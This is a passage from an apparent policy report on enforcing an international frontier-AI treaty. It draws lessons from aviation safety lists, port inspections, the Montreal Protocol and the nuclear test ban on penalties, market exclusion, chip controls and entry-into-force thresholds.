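A government can also respond in smaller steps. The New START treaty of 2010 limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia, which had already refused inspections, suspended its participation in February 2023, and how the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. The inspections stopped, but both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads and missiles. That main commitment lasted, at least on paper, until the treaty expired in February 2026.

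Reciprocity might deter the United States and China from breaking an AI treaty if each mainly feared that the other would gain an advantage. It would work badly against accidents and loss of control. If China trained a forbidden model and the United States responded by training one too, there would be two dangerous models instead of one. A treaty could limit this risk by letting countries respond to a breach only by suspending duties that are less dangerous to suspend, such as data sharing, while keeping the ban on the most dangerous systems in force.

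### Vetoes and calendars in an AI treaty

Iran, North Korea and Syria had protectors on the Security Council, but the leading AI states, the United States and China, could veto resolutions against themselves. Most other countries with well-known frontier developers are allies of one of the two or, like France and Britain, permanent members. An AI treaty cannot remove the veto, because amending the UN Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members.

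The other difficulty is delay. The IAEA's Board usually meets five times a year. It can meet sooner if needed, but its members often take months to agree on a text and gather votes. The table shows the delay in each case and how many training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could complete in that time, at 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed.

| Case | Interval | Days | Training runs |
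|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2025 | Snapback notice to return of sanctions | 30 | 10 |
| Syria, 2020–2021 | Investigators' report to loss of voting rights | 378 | 130 |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | Board's finding to vote on reporting it | 454 | 155 |
| Iran, 2005–2006 | Board's finding to first UN sanctions | 455 | 155 |
| North Korea, 2003–2006 | Board's report to first UN sanctions | 1,340 | 460 |

Even snapback, by far the fastest of these procedures, took as long as ten such runs.

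### What a drafter can change

The treaty could have a panel of technical experts decide whether a breach had occurred, using criteria in an annex, and leave governments to decide only how to respond. To protect the panel's finding from political bargaining, it could stand unless two-thirds of the parties voted to overturn it within, say, ten days. The World Trade Organization has a stronger rule for its trade disputes, under which a panel's ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it or a party appeals. But governments can still weaken such a system by refusing to staff it. The United States blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019.

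Separation would prevent governments from bargaining over embarrassing cases the way South Korea's allies could in 2004. The United States and China would also ask who chose the experts. Each would probably demand that some of its own nationals sit on the panel, and might refuse to join the treaty if foreigners could outvote those nationals on a finding against one of its leading companies.

Automatic interim measures would deal with the delay most directly. If inspectors found an undeclared run, or a state refused them entry, the state would have to pause the run and secure any copies at once, while the board considered the case. The pause would end after 14 days unless the board extended it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go further, proposing hardware that could shut down large clusters automatically once they passed a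 limit. They also suggest licensing chips offline, so that a chip could do only a set amount of work before it needed a new licence. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready.

A mistaken 14-day pause at a data centre with 100,000 chips would cost about $67 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, not counting the developer's lost lead. The treaty could set up a fund to compensate developers whom the board later cleared. Governments would find losing control harder to accept than the cost. A duty on the host government to order the pause would probably attract more parties than an automatic shutdown, but that government could ignore it.

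Reversed voting would suit the stage after the pause. The treaty would list the consequences of a breach in advance, and they would take effect unless the treaty's council voted to stop them. In 2015 Russia and China gave up their power to protect another country, Iran. Under an AI treaty, they and the United States would have to give up the power to protect themselves, a much larger concession. Also, the Security Council had already adopted the Iran sanctions and only had to restore them, but the parties to an AI treaty would need to agree on penalties before anyone had broken a rule. They might settle on an expiry date for reversed voting, as in the Iran deal, or on mild penalties such as a loss of voting rights.

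Fixed deadlines would probably deter the fewest states. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer another's request for clarification, and If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* cuts this to five because digital developments can spread quickly. A short deadline favours governments with large technical staffs, and smaller parties might want help from the secretariat before accepting one. Missing a deadline also needs to have a consequence. The IAEA's statute requires its Board to report breaches but sets no date, and the Board twice postponed its report on Iran. Resolution 2231 required the Security Council's president to call a vote if nobody else did, and the sanctions returned on the thirtieth day.

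## Making access to markets and supplies depend on compliance

The Security Council needs nine votes and no veto to impose sanctions, but any government acting alone can close its airports to unsafe foreign airlines, detain a dangerous ship in its ports, or refuse to buy a chemical from a country outside a treaty. These penalties work only if the offender wants access to something the other country controls. For AI, that could be chips, cloud computing or customers.

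### Airlines whose governments fail an audit

The Chicago Convention already allows a government to turn away airlines from a country that supervises them badly. Article 6 requires a scheduled airline to have permission from each country it serves, and states have to recognise foreign certificates only if the issuing country meets ICAO's minimum standards.

ICAO provides much of the evidence. Its audit programme, compulsory for all members since 1999, examines governments, not airlines. Auditors check eight subjects, such as a country's aviation laws, the training of its inspectors and its licensing of airlines. If they find that a government has let an operator work below the minimum standards and that this creates an immediate danger, ICAO declares a significant safety concern. The government gets a short time to fix the problem before ICAO publishes a warning, often called a red flag.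 ICAO cannot ground an airline, so other governments decide how to respond.

The United States makes its own assessment of countries on the same eight subjects. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the agency assesses whether a country can meet ICAO standards, not whether individual airlines can. It puts countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and those that do not in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones or sell seats jointly with American airlines.

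The European Union goes further and bans airlines outright. If a government cannot supervise its airlines properly, the European Commission can bar all of them, including any it does not know about, as its *EU Air Safety List* explains. In November 2026 the list covered 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026). The total was the same in June, when the others were 22 Russian airlines and six individual carriers from elsewhere, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja Europejska ogłosiła nową czarną listę linii lotniczych*.

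A country-wide ban also affects well-run airlines. Tanzania joined the list in June 2025, and the ban covers its national carrier whatever that airline's own record. Such a ban gives good airlines a reason to press their government for better supervision, though it punishes them for something they cannot fix themselves. The Commission can make exceptions, as it has for two airlines from Angola.

In April 2022, the Commission added 20 Russian airlines to the EU's air safety list because they were flying foreign-owned aircraft without valid certificates of airworthiness. Russia had invaded Ukraine less than two months earlier, and the European Commission (2022) insisted that the listing was a safety decision and not another sanction. Sceptics could reasonably doubt that, given the timing, but anyone could check that the certificates were missing. The listing changed little, because the EU had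 closed its airspace to Russian aircraft in February.

The Commission believes the list works partly by prevention, because governments under scrutiny improve their oversight to keep their airlines off it. This is plausible, though the Commission is judging its own policy. Governments whose airlines stay on the list presumably found improvement hardest. Kyrgyzstan's airlines, for example, were on it from 2006 until June 2026.

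### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

Thailand shows how these systems work together. ICAO audited the country in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how it licensed airlines. In March, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO published its red flag on 18 June, and in October the Thai government replaced its aviation department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT).

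The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 on 1 December 2015. Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) attributes the downgrade to a shortage of technical officers and problems with certification for transporting hazardous goods. The EU considered much the same evidence, also in December 2015, and did not ban Thailand's airlines.

The American downgrade had little immediate effect because Thai Airways had ended its loss-making route to Los Angeles five weeks earlier. But a Category 2 airline may only keep its existing flights, not add new ones, so Thai Airways could not return to the United States for nearly a decade. The Asian restrictions probably hurt more at first, because several Thai budget airlines had planned to grow in Japan and South Korea.

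CAAT hired foreign specialists and made every airline with international flights reapply for its operating certificate. In September 2017 it suspended international flights by about a dozen airlines that had not finished the process. ICAO removed the red flag that October, after about 28 months.

The American rating took much longer to recover. An FAA team visited for a technical review in February 2019 (CAAT, 2019). According to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025), a full reassessment began only in November 2024 and produced 36 findings that Thailand had to correct. The FAA made its final visit from 10 to 12 March 2025 and restored Category 1 on 22 April. Thai airlines could then plan flights to the United States again, subject to security checks and a review of the air services agreement between the two countries. The Pattaya News' *Thailands Aviation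 Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA* (2025) reports that the upgrade also made it possible to add services to other countries, such as South Korea.

The rating never restricted American airlines. United Airlines resumed flights to Bangkok on 26 October 2025 after more than 11 years away, so it had left before the downgrade. CAAT (2025) nevertheless presented its return as a sign of confidence in Thai safety.

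Other countries recovered faster than Thailand. India spent 14 months in Category 2 from January 2014, and Mexico spent almost 28 months there from May 2021. Mexican airlines had a large American business to protect, while Thai airlines had almost none. The pandemic also delayed Thailand, but the comparison suggests that exclusion works faster when the excluded country loses something it values.

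### Detaining ships in port

Ports apply similar pressure to ships. Under SOLAS, the main convention on ship safety, inspectors in a foreign port normally accept a ship's certificates. If they have clear grounds to believe the ship does not match them, they can inspect it fully and detain it until it can sail safely. The owner pays for the repairs and loses the ship's earnings while it is detained.

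Inspectors must also treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than ships from parties. An owner therefore gains nothing by registering a ship in a country outside the convention, at least if the ship calls at ports that enforce it.

Port authorities in Europe and Canada coordinate their ship inspections through the Paris MOU, a 1982 agreement. In 2023 and 2024 they carried out roughly 17,000 inspections a year and detained the ship in about 4 per cent of them. They also rank the countries where ships are registered by those ships' records over three years. If a ship registered in a country on the resulting black list is detained for a third time within three years, all the region's ports can refuse it entry for at least three months, and the bans get longer with each repeat.

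Port inspectors can detain a ship within hours of finding a fault, without any ruling against the ship's government. But they can detain only ships that call at their ports. Since 2022 a large fleet of old tankers, often with doubtful insurance and registration, has carried Russian oil to buyers in Asia, and many of these ships have little need to enter ports with strict inspections. A developer that sold AI only at home and to friendly countries would be similarly hard to reach.

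### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol itself restricted trade with countries that did not join. Under Article 4, parties had to stop importing the listed CFCs and halons from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-parties of certain products containing these chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country outside the treaty could still make CFCs, but it had fewer places to sell them.

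South Korea, which exported cars and household appliances to countries in the treaty, joined in 1992. The trade ban was probably one reason, though money for developing countries also made joining more attractive. The ban did not apply to a country outside the treaty if the parties found that it was already following the protocol's controls. This exception made the ban easier to defend as protection for the ozone layer, because a country could avoid the ban without joining.

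The drafters had also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. The parties decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Customs officers could find CFCs in a refrigerator but could not tell by examining a circuit board whether CFCs had been used to clean it.

The protocol is more lenient with its own members. An Implementation Committee of ten parties, two from each of five regions, hears cases of non-compliance. Another party, the secretariat or the country itself can raise a case. The committee looks for a solution and makes recommendations to the meeting of all the parties, which decides whether to offer help, issue a caution or suspend the country's rights under the protocol, including rights to trade in the controlled chemicals.

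In 1995 Russia warned that it could not stop using CFCs by the January 1996 deadline. That December, over its objections, the parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals and linked international funding to its progress. Foreign donors later paid to close the Russian factories. Russia stayed in the treaty, and its production stopped at the end of 2000, nearly five years late.

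### Whether penalties or help make states comply

Researchers disagree about which part of such a response matters. In *On Compliance*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) argued that governments usually intend to keep their treaties because they negotiated the terms in their own interest, feel some obligation to honour them, and would spend too much official time reconsidering every commitment. When governments break a treaty, they wrote, the usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of money or trained staff, and the years it can take to change an industry.

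Chayes and Chayes argue that sanctions mostly punish governments for problems that punishment cannot solve, are expensive for the countries that impose them, and are rarely used against strong states. They would rather have governments share information, settle disputes about what a treaty means, and help those that fall behind. Political scientists call this the managerial approach.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was generally high and that states seldom used penalties, but thought this might be because most treaties required very little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moved states from what they would have done without it. If a treaty required AI companies to publish safety policies that they already published, compliance would be almost perfect but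 would not be evidence of the treaty's value.

The more a treaty requires each party to give up, the more one party can gain by cheating while the others comply. Downs and his colleagues therefore expected such deeper treaties to need stronger penalties. They warned that negotiators who learned from the record of shallow treaties would wrongly conclude that they could do without enforcement.

The cases here partly support both sides. Thailand's regulator lacked qualified staff, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, and penalties could not have fixed that quickly. Yet the government replaced its aviation department only after other countries had begun to restrict its airlines. Russia needed money to close its CFC plants, but the parties also limited what those plants could export in the meantime. In both cases, pressure gave the government a reason to act and outside help made action possible.

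A frontier AI treaty would probably be deep for the two leading states, since it could make them give up models they expect to be valuable. Neither lacks engineers or money, so the managerial approach suits them less well than it suits a smaller country that wants to supervise a new data centre but has nobody qualified to do it.

### What 224 studies show

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) examines what makes treaties effective. A search of 11 databases returned 24,096 records, which yielded 224 quantitative studies of treaties involving more than two countries. The paper combines the results of the 82 better-quality studies.

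The studies measured different things, from trade flows to child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and it shows how clearly the effect stands out from chance. The team could then compare treaties across six fields and look for features associated with better results.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that the team found no measurable benefit overall in the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security). Some treaties appeared to do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments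 may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

The team also compared procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, were associated with better results. This seems to strongly support Downs and his colleagues, and Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without such mechanisms.

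The evidence does not justify so firm a conclusion, because researchers cannot assign treaties to governments at random. Governments choose which treaties get enforcement clauses, and they may accept the clauses mainly when they already intend to comply. Treaties with these clauses would then have better results even if the clauses did nothing. Conversely, governments may demand strict enforcement where they most expect cheating, which would make the clauses look less effective than they are.

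A small effect in a very large study can produce a higher Z-statistic than a big effect in a small one, so the figures are a better guide to how sure researchers can be than to how much a treaty changed. Failing to find an effect also doesn't prove that there was none. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties have either not worked or have had too little rigorous study.

Hoffman and his colleagues also found larger effects when studies measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. They think negotiation and signature may change what governments regard as normal. But a government may also sign when it has already decided to change its policy, so the improvement could have come without the treaty.

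The comparison of enforcement clauses also does not directly test the kind of exclusion used in aviation. The FAA's ratings and the EU's list come from domestic law, and the Chicago Convention does not require anyone to use them. A study that sorts treaties by their text could class the convention as having weak enforcement and miss the strongest pressure on its members. Drafters of an AI treaty could reasonably treat the study as a warning against relying on reporting and oversight alone, and look elsewhere for evidence on which penalty to choose.

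### Chips, cloud computing and customers

Governments could exclude an AI developer or its country at three points, and the effects would be different at each.

| What other countries withhold | Who controls it | How soon it would hurt | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and the machines that make them | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Over months or years | Installed chips keep working |
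| Cloud computing | Mostly American companies | Within days | Large developers have their own data centres |
| Customers | Any large market, such as the EU or India | Revenue falls at once | Internal and military use continue |

A ban on new chips would do little to stop a breach already under way. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, could complete about 125 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each in the year after deliveries stopped. The ban would matter more to a developer that needed newer chips, or many more of them, for its next model. A cloud provider, by contrast, could stop a customer's training run partway through.

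*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining limits on chip exports with bans on imports from countries that an international body has not certified. The import ban would also cover goods whose supply chains include AI from those countries. A finished product may show no sign of which model helped design it, so this extension looks similar to the ban on circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, which the parties to the Montreal Protocol abandoned.

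Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a simpler plan that needs no new agency at first. In an October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they argue that EU members and countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa should set common safety requirements. To sell in any of these markets, an AI company would first have to submit its models to pre-release testing and independent audits. The governments would share test facilities and an incident-monitoring system. LaForge and Orr want them to prepare a joint position and clear red lines for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

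These countries have more than two billion people and a combined economy about as large as that of the United States. They also have some of the law they need. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that breaks its rules, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Italy tried a version of this alone in 2023. At the end of March its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data and a check on users' ages. Italy got results quickly despite being a single medium-sized market, but OpenAI could make these changes without delaying a model or giving up a capability.

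A more demanding requirement would need a larger penalty. Suppose that a forbidden training run is worth $20 billion to a developer, that it has an even chance of being detected, and that exclusion from the market would cost the developer $2 billion in profit each month. The expected cost is then $1 billion per month of exclusion, so the exclusion would have to last more than 20 months to deter the run. If the developer or its government thought the model was worth $500 billion, the exclusion would have to last over 40 years. Market penalties therefore fail to deter a developer or government that sees a chance of a decisive lead, because no loss of customers can outweigh it.

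Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* calls the pursuit of this kind of leverage unrealistic and argues that safety advocates in middle powers should focus on making AI deployment go well at home. The shortage of computing power gives this view some support, because a developer that cannot serve all its customers can leave one market and sell the same capacity in another. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* lists a possible shortage of tokens, the units of text in which companies sell access to models, as one of three reasons for American developers to serve American buyers first.

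LaForge and Orr's plan still has some value. Developers want to sell widely, and one set of tests for many countries would cost them less than several different ones, so they might well accept testing and audits. They would be much less likely to abandon a valuable training run for the same benefits.

### Who could exclude the United States or China

The United States is the country best placed to exclude others, and it already does so without a treaty. In 2025 it required licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, a decision it later reversed, according to Brookings. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of the company's models. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. American rules also apply to some chip-making equipment made abroad with American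 technology.

These controls are less useful for enforcing a treaty than their strength suggests. China is already subject to many of them, so the United States cannot threaten to impose them if China breaks an AI agreement. The United States would have to relax some of them in return for inspections, and promise to restore them only after a breach. The H20 reversal shows that an American government can relax controls, but the new limits in November 2026 on Chinese access to overseas data centres tightened them. China would also want assurance that the controls would not return for commercial reasons.

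Political alignment already affects access to chips. The Geneva Graduate Institute describes Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips, computing power and critical minerals, as open only to countries that align with the United States. A government that meets every safety standard but has poor relations with the United States might gain nothing by complying. Aviation works better in this respect because Thailand could regain its rating by correcting 36 specific faults.

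Excluding the United States would require a coalition of its own allies. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korea makes much of the specialised memory. Forethought discusses a bargain in which middle powers keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them access to frontier AI. The same post considers giving allies a way to destroy American data centres if that access stopped, but only much later, once the world had fully recognised the strategic importance of advanced AI.

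Even the milder threat to stop supplying chips would be hard to carry out. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and the Dutch chipmaking machines contain important American parts. A ban on chips for American companies would also destroy much of the suppliers' business. These governments might use their position to negotiate over access, but they would be unlikely to cut off the United States over a safety violation.

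Exclusion would affect China differently because its companies have a very large market at home, and some publish their models for anyone to download. They would lose some revenue and influence if foreign markets closed to them, but their survival would not be at risk. Smaller countries that want to host data centres or build on foreign models have the most to lose. AI exclusion would therefore put the most pressure on governments that have the least effect on the danger, as the aviation lists do.

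### Evasion through third countries

Chips are harder to track than airliners, which have to land where inspectors can see them. They are small and valuable, and traders can resell them several times before they reach a forbidden buyer. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If that many H100s were in one data centre, they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two days at 40 per cent of their rated speed. The smuggled chips were probably spread over many sites, which would make a run on that scale much harder.

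CFC smuggling grew in the mid-1990s, when rich countries had ended most production but developing countries could still make the chemicals legally. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to require licences for imports and exports of controlled substances, so that officials could check one country's export records against another's import records. An AI treaty could allow the same check on chips by giving each one a serial number and requiring sellers to report every transfer. The main trading and transit countries would need to join, even if they had no AI developers.

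Renting computing power avoids customs altogether. In a close parallel, EU aviation rules sometimes let a banned airline serve Europe with aircraft and crews leased from an approved airline. This is safe enough because the aircraft and crews still meet the approved airline's standards, but a data centre's good security does not make a customer's training run safe. The treaty would therefore have to oblige cloud companies to identify their large customers and refuse those under exclusion, including any that hide behind a shell company.

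Neither measure can control models that people have downloaded. Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions on the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the company's published models and run them on their own machines. A market ban can reduce the income from a downloadable model, but it cannot remove the copies people have.

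### Trade law and retaliation

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to discriminate between one another's goods and, with some exceptions, not to ban imports or exports. A rule that cut some countries off from markets or chip supplies could break these promises. Much of the trade in AI would count as services, which fall under separate rules that depend partly on which markets each country has agreed to open.

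WTO law allows exceptions, including for conservation and for measures necessary to protect human life or health. The best guide for an AI treaty may be a dispute over shrimp. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body accepted the aim of the ban but ruled against the way the United States applied it, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries and not with others. The United States then allowed countries to qualify with other methods that protected turtles equally well, and the appeals body accepted the revised rule in 2001.

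An AI rule would be easier to defend if it copied these features. Its standards should apply to both domestic and foreign developers, and a non-party that met them by other means should get the same access as a party. The ozone treaty treated compliant non-parties this way, and no country ever challenged its trade ban before the WTO. A ban on all of a rival country's products, however safe they were, would be much harder to justify.

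Governments can also rely on an exception to WTO rules for essential security interests. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled for the first time that it could review such claims. The United States has long argued that each government decides for itself what its security requires. If every party to an AI treaty took that position, any of them could cut off supplies for any reason and claim to be enforcing the treaty.

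The middle powers could face retaliation even if their requirement were legal. The Trump administration threatened supporters of the shipping emissions plan with tariffs, although the plan was going through the IMO's normal procedure. It could do the same to governments that shut American AI companies out of their markets. LaForge and Orr's coalition could reduce this risk by promising in advance to act together, because a tariff on 30 countries would hurt American buyers more than a tariff on one. Each member would still be tempted to drop the requirement in exchange for an exemption from the tariffs.

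Governments would find it easier to keep enforcing market restrictions if the treaty made enforcement the default. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to write the restrictions into their own law before they can be certified. A government would then have to pass new legislation to stop enforcing them, and would risk losing its own access to other members' markets if it did.

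## Bringing states in and letting them leave

Governments can use access to their markets to enforce a treaty only if enough of them have joined. The clauses on joining and leaving usually come near the end of a treaty, and negotiators often settle them last, when time is short. A mistake in these clauses can keep a finished treaty from taking effect.

### Why the nuclear test ban is still not in force

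The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), it enters into force 180 days after all 44 states in its Annex 2 have ratified it. Negotiators chose the states that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament (the Geneva forum that wrote the treaty), had taken part in its 1996 session, and appeared in one of two IAEA lists of countries with nuclear reactors. The 44 included every nuclear-armed state, but also Bangladesh, Peru and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, all three of which have ratified, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*.

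Britain, Russia and China had insisted on a list of this kind because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel could continue. India objected to making its ratification a condition of the treaty's entry into force. Because the Conference worked by consensus, India was able to block the text in August 1996. Supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September, an unusual way to end such a negotiation (Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026)). India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and in 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

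At the end of 2008, 148 states had ratified the test ban treaty, but nine of the 44 whose ratification it needs to take effect had not, according to Patricia Lewis's foreword to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), a history of the negotiations. By the end of August 2026, another 31 states had ratified, bringing the total to 179, but nine of the 44 were still missing, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports. The number was unchanged because Indonesia ratified in 2012 and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

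The states that have ratified can hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, but they decide by consensus and cannot waive the requirement that every listed state ratify. At the September 2025 conference, they could only express regret at the lack of progress and urge the remaining nine to ratify.

The treaty has still been useful. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades, though other pressures also discouraged testing. In 1996 the signatories set up a preparatory commission, which began building a worldwide monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to take effect. In 2006, when the network was only 60 per cent complete, 20 of its stations detected North Korea's first test. By September 2025 the network had 307 certified facilities. However, on-site inspections cannot start until the treaty is in force. An AI treaty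 could have a similar commission to count chips and test monitoring devices while legislatures debate ratification.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty set a more modest condition for entry into force, requiring ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, plus 40 other states. It did not name France or China, though both already had nuclear weapons. The treaty entered into force in March 1970, 22 years before either joined.

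The 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America set a very demanding condition for entering into force but let each state waive it for itself. Mexico and others could therefore apply the treaty among themselves from 1969, while Argentina, Brazil and Chile did not fully join until 1994.

### Counting computing power instead of countries

The Montreal Protocol set thresholds for entry into force and did not name the states that had to ratify. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*, it needed at least 11 ratifications, from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. Because the drafters chose a past year, no government could increase its weight by using more CFCs. A ratification by the European Community did not count in addition to those of its members. Enough states ratified for the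 protocol to take effect on its target date.

An AI treaty could use shares of the world's AI computing power in the same way. A country with share s is indispensable if the threshold is above 1 − s, because all the other countries together cannot reach it.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 per cent was in China, including chips that China makes itself (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). All other countries had about 18 per cent. A threshold above 28 per cent of this computing power therefore cannot be met without the United States, and one above about 90 per cent cannot be met without China.

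| Share required | Smallest groups that could meet it |
|---|---|
| 25% | The United States alone, or China with others holding 15% |
| 55%, as in Kyoto | The United States alone |
| Two-thirds, as in Montreal | The United States alone |
| 75% | The United States with China, or with others holding 3% |
| 85% | The United States with others holding 13%, or with China and others holding 3% |
| 95% | The United States with China and others holding 13% |

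With Montreal's formula, the United States and any ten small countries could bring an AI treaty into force without China. Raising the threshold above 90 per cent of the world's computing power would prevent this, but at 95 per cent, any group of countries with more than 5 per cent could hold up the treaty and might demand concessions for ratifying, as Russia did over Kyoto.

Negotiators would also argue about the figures. In Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters in May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China 15 per cent, which would put the two thresholds at 25 and 85 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share will rise from about 11 per cent to around 15 per cent by 2031. Counting chips by owner rather than by location would change the figures again, since Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of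 the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Smuggled chips make China's share harder to establish. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, was about 3 per cent of the world's stock, so the range is roughly 1 to 7 per cent. A government is unlikely to declare smuggled chips, even if doing so would give it more weight in a treaty formula.

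A fixed base year would prevent a race to build data centres for influence, but it would soon be out of date. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, those counted in the base year would be only an eighth of the total three years later.

A simpler rule would require ratification by the United States and China, plus perhaps ten other states. Either country could then keep the treaty from taking effect, but a treaty missing one of them would leave much frontier development unregulated anyway. A waiver like the Latin American one would let the states that had ratified go ahead after, say, two years. They might want to start with incident reporting and inspection, and delay any limits that would put them at a disadvantage.

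### Money, time and technology as reasons to join

The ozone treaty's trade measures pressed countries to join, but developing countries also wanted help. Under Article 5 of the 1987 text, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year could delay compliance by ten years. India and China still stayed out because they would eventually have to pay for substitutes to solve a problem that richer countries had mostly caused.

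In London in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. The fund had $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A committee with seven members from each group controls the money, and its decisions need a majority in each group. The amended treaty also has an article on technology transfer (NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019)). Developing countries had until 2010 to stop consuming CFCs, 14 years longer than industrialised ones.

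The fund would be easier to copy than the grace period. An extra year of CFC use in a developing country did limited damage to the ozone layer, but a single dangerous AI model could harm people everywhere. If an AI treaty exempted some countries from its compute threshold for ten years, developers could move there to train models that the treaty prohibited elsewhere. New parties could reasonably have extra time to set up a regulator or train inspectors, but the threshold should apply to them from the start. This would be a small burden for most of them because they have no frontier developers.

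The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered technology instead of money. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges parties to share equipment, materials and information as fully as possible. In return, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. Under Article VI, all parties also promised to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament, and many states without weapons believe that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise.

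Peaceful nuclear help can also advance a weapons programme. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries responded by coordinating their export controls, and some developing countries complained that this denied them what Article IV of the treaty promised. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from a central restriction, which gave a state outside the treaty much of the trade meant to reward membership.

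An AI treaty could offer three things:

- **Models.** Countries could use frontier models over the internet, and the provider could cut off a state that left. Users could still misuse the models for hacking or train their own models on the answers. Giving a government its own copy would be much riskier, because it could remove the safeguards and would keep the copy after leaving.
- **Computing power.** Time in a monitored data centre abroad would help universities and companies without giving their government any chips. A data centre on the country's own territory would be more attractive, but the government could use it for forbidden training after leaving the treaty.
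- **Safety expertise.** Foreign specialists could train regulators and help them test models. This carries less risk, although someone who knows how to test for a dangerous ability may also learn how to bring it out.

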